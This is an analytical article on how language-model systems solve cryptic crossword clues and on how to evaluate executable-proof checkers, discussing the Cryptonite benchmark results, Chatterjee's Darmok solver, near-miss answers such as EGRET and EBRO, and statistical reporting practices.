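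The proof of RUDE failed partly because RUD and ASS don't spell RUDE, which Python can check exactly. JAVA would have been a harder test because it has four letters and fits the real definition, so the checker could reject it only on its wordplay.

EGRET, which the system guessed more often than HERON for "wader woman has on (5)", is a more useful near-miss than RUDE because the system came up with it unprompted. Andrews and Witteveen print three of the explanations that their model wrote for it:

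| Explanation for EGRET | Letters it produces | What has to reject it |
|---|---|---|
| HER ("woman") on top of REG ("on", as in having the heating on) | HERREG | the join |
| EG ("woman has") + RET ("on") | EGRET | the synonym test |
| HER ("woman") around EG | HEGER or HEEGR | the join |

An exact check on the letters rejects two of the three explanations, however lenient the synonym test is. The third spells the answer correctly, so its proof fails only if the synonym test rejects EG or RET. Near-misses like this test the weakest part of the checker. They also take no extra work to collect, since most of the 20 guesses for a typical clue are wrong.

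### The 2025 results

In 2025, Andrews and Witteveen tested the whole system on Cryptonite, a collection of 523,000 clues from *The Times* and *The Telegraph*. Each method received one clue at a time, without crossing letters, and could give only one answer. The table shows the percentage of clues each method solved in the validation set, which developers can use while building a system, and in the test set, which they hold back for the final measurement.

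| Method | Validation | Test | Clues in each sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2's first guess | 21.7 | 15.9 | 1,000 |
| Gemma2's most probable guess out of 20 | 23.9 | 22.7 | 500 |
| Guess with the most probable explanation | 21.0 | 20.5 | 200 |
| Gemma2's most frequent guess out of 20 | 26.6 | 25.5 | 1,000 |
| GPT-4o, with five examples | 29.8 | 27.6 | 1,000 |
| Full system, with Gemini 1.5 Flash as formaliser | 28.0 | 32.5 | 200 |

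On the test clues, the full system beat GPT-4o by 4.9 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is about 3.6 points at these sample sizes, so the lead could easily be luck. Andrews and Witteveen used their own statistical model to estimate a 92% probability that their system was really better. On the validation clues, GPT-4o was ahead by 1.8 points. Andrews and Witteveen call that GPT-4o score surprisingly strong and point out that nobody outside OpenAI knows what the model was trained on, so it could have seen some of the clues.

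On the two sets combined, the full system scored 30.3% and GPT-4o scored 28.7%, a difference of 1.6 points with a standard error of 2.5. On this evidence the two were about equal, which was still a good result for a system built from small models. One of those models, Gemini 1.5 Flash, solved only 6.5% of the test clues by itself.

The second and third rows of the table are ablations that test how much the checker contributes by replacing it with the probability that Gemma2 assigned to its own guesses or explanations. Both did worse than the full system, but they also did worse than choosing the most frequent guess, so that is the stronger baseline.

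The full system beat the most frequent guess by seven points on the test set, but the two figures come from samples of different sizes, and accuracy can vary between samples. The most frequent guess was right on 26.6% of the 1,000 validation clues and on 28.0% of the 200 clues that the full system attempted, which was the same as the full system's accuracy on those 200.

In the evaluation script that Chatterjee examined, the full system gave 56 right answers, 28 from proofs and 28 from falling back on the most frequent guess. The most frequent guess was also right for 56 clues overall, so it must have been right for 28 of the clues that had a proof. If the proofs corrected any wrong guesses, they therefore also replaced an equal number of right guesses with wrong answers.

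The 28 clues also don't show how reliable a proof was, because the script's totals leave out how many clues had one. The proved answer was right 70% of the time if 40 clues had a proof, but 19% if 150 did.

Even a perfect checker would have missed more than half of the clues, because in Andrews and Witteveen's chart the 20 guesses include the right answer for fewer than half of them. If the true figure was 45%, a perfect checker would have raised the test score from 25.5% to 45%, and the actual checker achieved about a third of that gain. An end-to-end score depends on the quality of both the guesses and the checking, so it is a poor measure of either.

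On the easier "Quick" clues, the system solved roughly one fewer clue in each sample than the most frequent guess would have. Andrews and Witteveen attribute this loss to false proofs that overruled good guesses. Judging from the percentages, the system solved 7 of 15 Quick clues in the test sample and 3 of 13 in the validation sample. The most frequent guess, at its usual rates, would have solved about 8 and 4, respectively.

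### What has changed since

By late 2026, solving clues no longer required a system like this one. Chatterjee's Darmok solved all 210 championship clues and finished the final in 6 minutes 52 seconds, more than three minutes ahead of the human champion. GPT-6 Astra solved 21 grids perfectly, each from a single prompt, getting all 630 answers right. It typically took about four and a half minutes per grid.

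Those puzzles came with crossing letters, which the Cryptonite tests did not provide. Darmok's opening pass is a closer comparison because models see each clue by itself. On 463 *Times* clues, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 70.6% within 90 seconds and Claude Fable 5 solved 81.4% within 150 seconds. The clues differ from those in the 2025 samples, but the gap from 32.5% is far too large for that to explain.

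Darmok uses no executable proofs. Unless a stronger answer conflicts, it accepts an answer that its main model proposes, that two other models agree on, or that a single model proposes and crossing letters from accepted answers support. Chatterjee considered using Andrews and Witteveen's checker to choose between candidates but dropped the idea after the trial in which all five proofs failed.

Asking the models to show their reasoning steps also added little. Chatterjee compared seven prompts and found no detectable effect on accuracy from putting the answer before the explanation, removing the request for a draft answer and a revision, or removing the separate fields for the definition and the type of wordplay. These models reason at length before they write their visible output, so they have probably found the wordplay before they fill in the fields.

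One of these comparisons nearly gave a false result. When Chatterjee removed the separate fields, Claude's score appeared to fall by 4.75 points because the program reading the output had thrown away 30 responses with stray commas or missing brackets. With a more tolerant program for every version of the prompt, the score rose by 0.65 points, well within the range of chance. An evaluation of a proof checker can go wrong in the same way if it counts unreadable proofs as failed ones.

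These results show that executable proofs are not needed to solve cryptic clues, but they provide little evidence about whether a proof helps someone check an answer they already have.

### Whether a proof helps someone check an answer

Prose explanations provide a rough baseline for executable proofs. In *Language Models are Crossword Solvers*, Saha, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo answer 100 clues and explain its reasoning. They then checked each explanation for factual and logical errors and agreed on a verdict.

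| | Sound explanation | Unsound explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 48 | 17 |
| Wrong answer | 13 | 22 |

Overall, 65% of the answers were right. The share was 79% among answers with a sound explanation and 44% among those with an unsound one. Explanations were sound for 74% of right answers and 37% of wrong ones, so a sound explanation about doubled the odds that the answer was right. That is weak evidence given the effort of reading explanations closely, although the model is now old.

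An executable proof could do better because a machine can check the letters, leaving the reader to judge only the claims about meaning. Andrews and Witteveen say their proofs give people useful reasoning to inspect, while commercial models often reach the right answer through reasoning that makes no sense. They did not test whether readers who saw a proof made fewer mistakes.

A proof can also justify the right answer with wrong reasoning. The answer to "Soldiers occupy a position around river (4)" is EBRO. OR ("soldiers", from "other ranks") and BE ("occupy a position") make ORBE, and "around" reverses it. In Chatterjee's trial, Gemini 2.5 Flash found the right answer but justified each letter separately, with E for "engineer", B for "base", R for "royal" and O for "round". A lenient abbreviation test might have passed that proof. It would have counted as a success if only the answer were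 scored, but it would have misled anyone who wanted to understand the clue.

A direct experiment would give readers a mixture of right and wrong answers. One group would see only the answers, another would also see prose explanations, and a third would also see proofs that had passed the checker. The experimenter would record how many right and wrong answers each group accepted and how long they took. The wrong answers in the proof group should be ones that had passed the checker, because those are the errors left for people to catch. Neither Andrews and Witteveen nor Chatterjee ran such an experiment.

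As models improve, a checker must also reject a much smaller share of right answers to be useful. During the last 43 days before the championship, Claude gave 1,286 answers with a stated confidence of at least 90 out of 100, and 99.5% of them were right, which leaves about six wrong. Suppose a checker rejected all six but also failed to prove 20% of the right answers. It would flag 262 answers for a person to review, and 256 of them would be right. Most people would soon stop paying attention to the warnings.

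### What an evaluation should report

An evaluation of a proof checker should report at least four things.

1. *Both error rates.* These are the share of right answers that never pass and the share of wrong answers that do, given as counts. Proofs that the checker could not evaluate need a separate count. For a sample of the right answers that pass, someone should also compare the proof with a human explanation, which would catch cases like EBRO. The number of wrong answers matters a great deal, because even a perfect score on 100 near-misses is consistent with a false-acceptance rate of up to 3%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 near-misses without a single pass.

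2. *Results by number of rewrites.* For each attempt, the evaluation should give the number of right and wrong answers that passed for the first time. Readers can then apply the formula for false acceptance, or simply read off the counts, to choose a limit that suits their own costs. The paired test recorded the number of rewrites for every proof but published only which answer won.

3. *Tests on several kinds of near-miss.* The most important are the solver's own wrong guesses, such as EGRET. Words that fit the definition and the length, as JAVA does, test whether the wordplay is doing any work. Results for each kind should appear separately, since a large number of easy cases would hide failures on the hard ones. Some clues should have no right answer on the list, so that the correct result is for nothing to pass.

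4. *A comparison at equal computing cost.* The most frequent guess needs no extra calls once the 20 guesses exist, while proving them can take hundreds. A fair comparison would spend the same amount on more guesses, or on a stronger model, and run every method on the same clues. It should also include the model's stated confidence, which is almost free. Claude's was informative: its answers were right 84.7% of the time at a confidence of 80 to 89 and 48.4% of the time at 70 to 79. Gemini's was nearly useless for this purpose, because it gave at least 90 to all but two of 1,211 answers.

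The uncertainty in each figure should reflect the number of separate clues or puzzles. Chatterjee calculates that 21 independent perfect grids would rule out a failure rate above 13.3% at 95% confidence. But the 21 grids came from GPT-6 Astra filling the same seven puzzles three times each, and seven perfect puzzles rule out only a rate above 34.8%. Similarly, five explanations for each of 100 clues are closer to 100 tests of a checker than to 500.
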